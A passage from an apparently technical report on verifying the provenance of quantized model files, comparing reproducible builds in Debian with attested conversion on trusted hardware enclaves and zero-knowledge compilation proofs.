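An earlier version of Patodiya's study attributed the broken files to faulty conversion because it compared them with another uploader's copies, which had been made with an imatrix. Only a rebuild with the same recipe showed that nothing had gone wrong during conversion. When two quantized copies differ, users should therefore check that both uploaders followed the same recipe before suspecting tampering.

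### Reproducible builds in Debian

The Linux distribution Debian faces a similar problem with ordinary software, since most users install compiled programs that they can't easily compare with the source code. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. When Debian builds a package, it records the build environment in a file. A separate service uses this file to repeat the build and compares the result with the published package.

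In May 2026, the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in Debian's next release and 97.7% of those for arm64. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the testing version, which becomes the next release, would no longer accept new packages that can't be reproduced or existing ones that stop being reproducible. Levsen adds that packages can get exceptions on request.

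Comparing 97% with zero out of 198 exaggerates the difference, because Debian counts successful rebuilds, while Liu and Tsai counted complete records. The trial, which rebuilt seven of eight files on x86, is closer to Debian's measure, but it was very small and used the most cooperative uploader.

Debian's main obstacles were also different. Levsen names timestamps and build folder names as the most common causes of mismatches, and developers can often remove these because they don't affect what a program does. In a GGUF file, the weights themselves differ, so removing metadata won't fix the mismatch. Uploaders have to turn off floating-point contraction or record the build environment, preferably both. If GGUF gained a field for the build environment, hubs could follow Debian's example and start by requiring it only for new uploads.

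### Conversion on trusted hardware

The kind of hardware that could vouch for a training run could also vouch for a conversion. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how this works with an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that the machine's owner can't read or alter:

1. The enclave produces a signed statement of the program it is running.
2. The model's owner checks the statement and sends the encrypted weights.
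3. The enclave decrypts the weights, quantizes them, and hashes both versions.
4. It publishes a signed statement that links the two hashes.

Anyone can then check, without repeating the conversion, that a file with the second hash came from weights with the first. The owner can keep the full-precision weights secret, which a public rebuild doesn't allow. The method also works when the conversion gives slightly different results each time, and Liu and Tsai suggest it for GPU-based quantization methods, which may not be repeatable.

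In exchange, users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. According to *Kettle* (2026), which applies the idea to ordinary software, reproducible builds require the least trust, while attested builds rely on the hardware to avoid rebuilding. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the conversion on several manufacturers' hardware so that users can decide which statement to believe. If the weights are secret, though, they could leak from each extra machine. Memory is also a limit. Schnabl and colleagues' 2025 prototype, which ran tests on models, used an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits, far smaller than the example model.

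*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a third option for compiled programs, a mathematical proof that a particular compiler produced a given file from a given source. Users can check the proof without repeating the compilation or trusting a chip maker, but stronger guarantees like this generally take more computation.

The hardware's statement identifies the quantizing program by its hash, so someone still has to check what that program does. Kettle's developers address this by making their own releases reproducible, which lets an outsider rebuild the program from its source code and compare its hash with the one the hardware reports.
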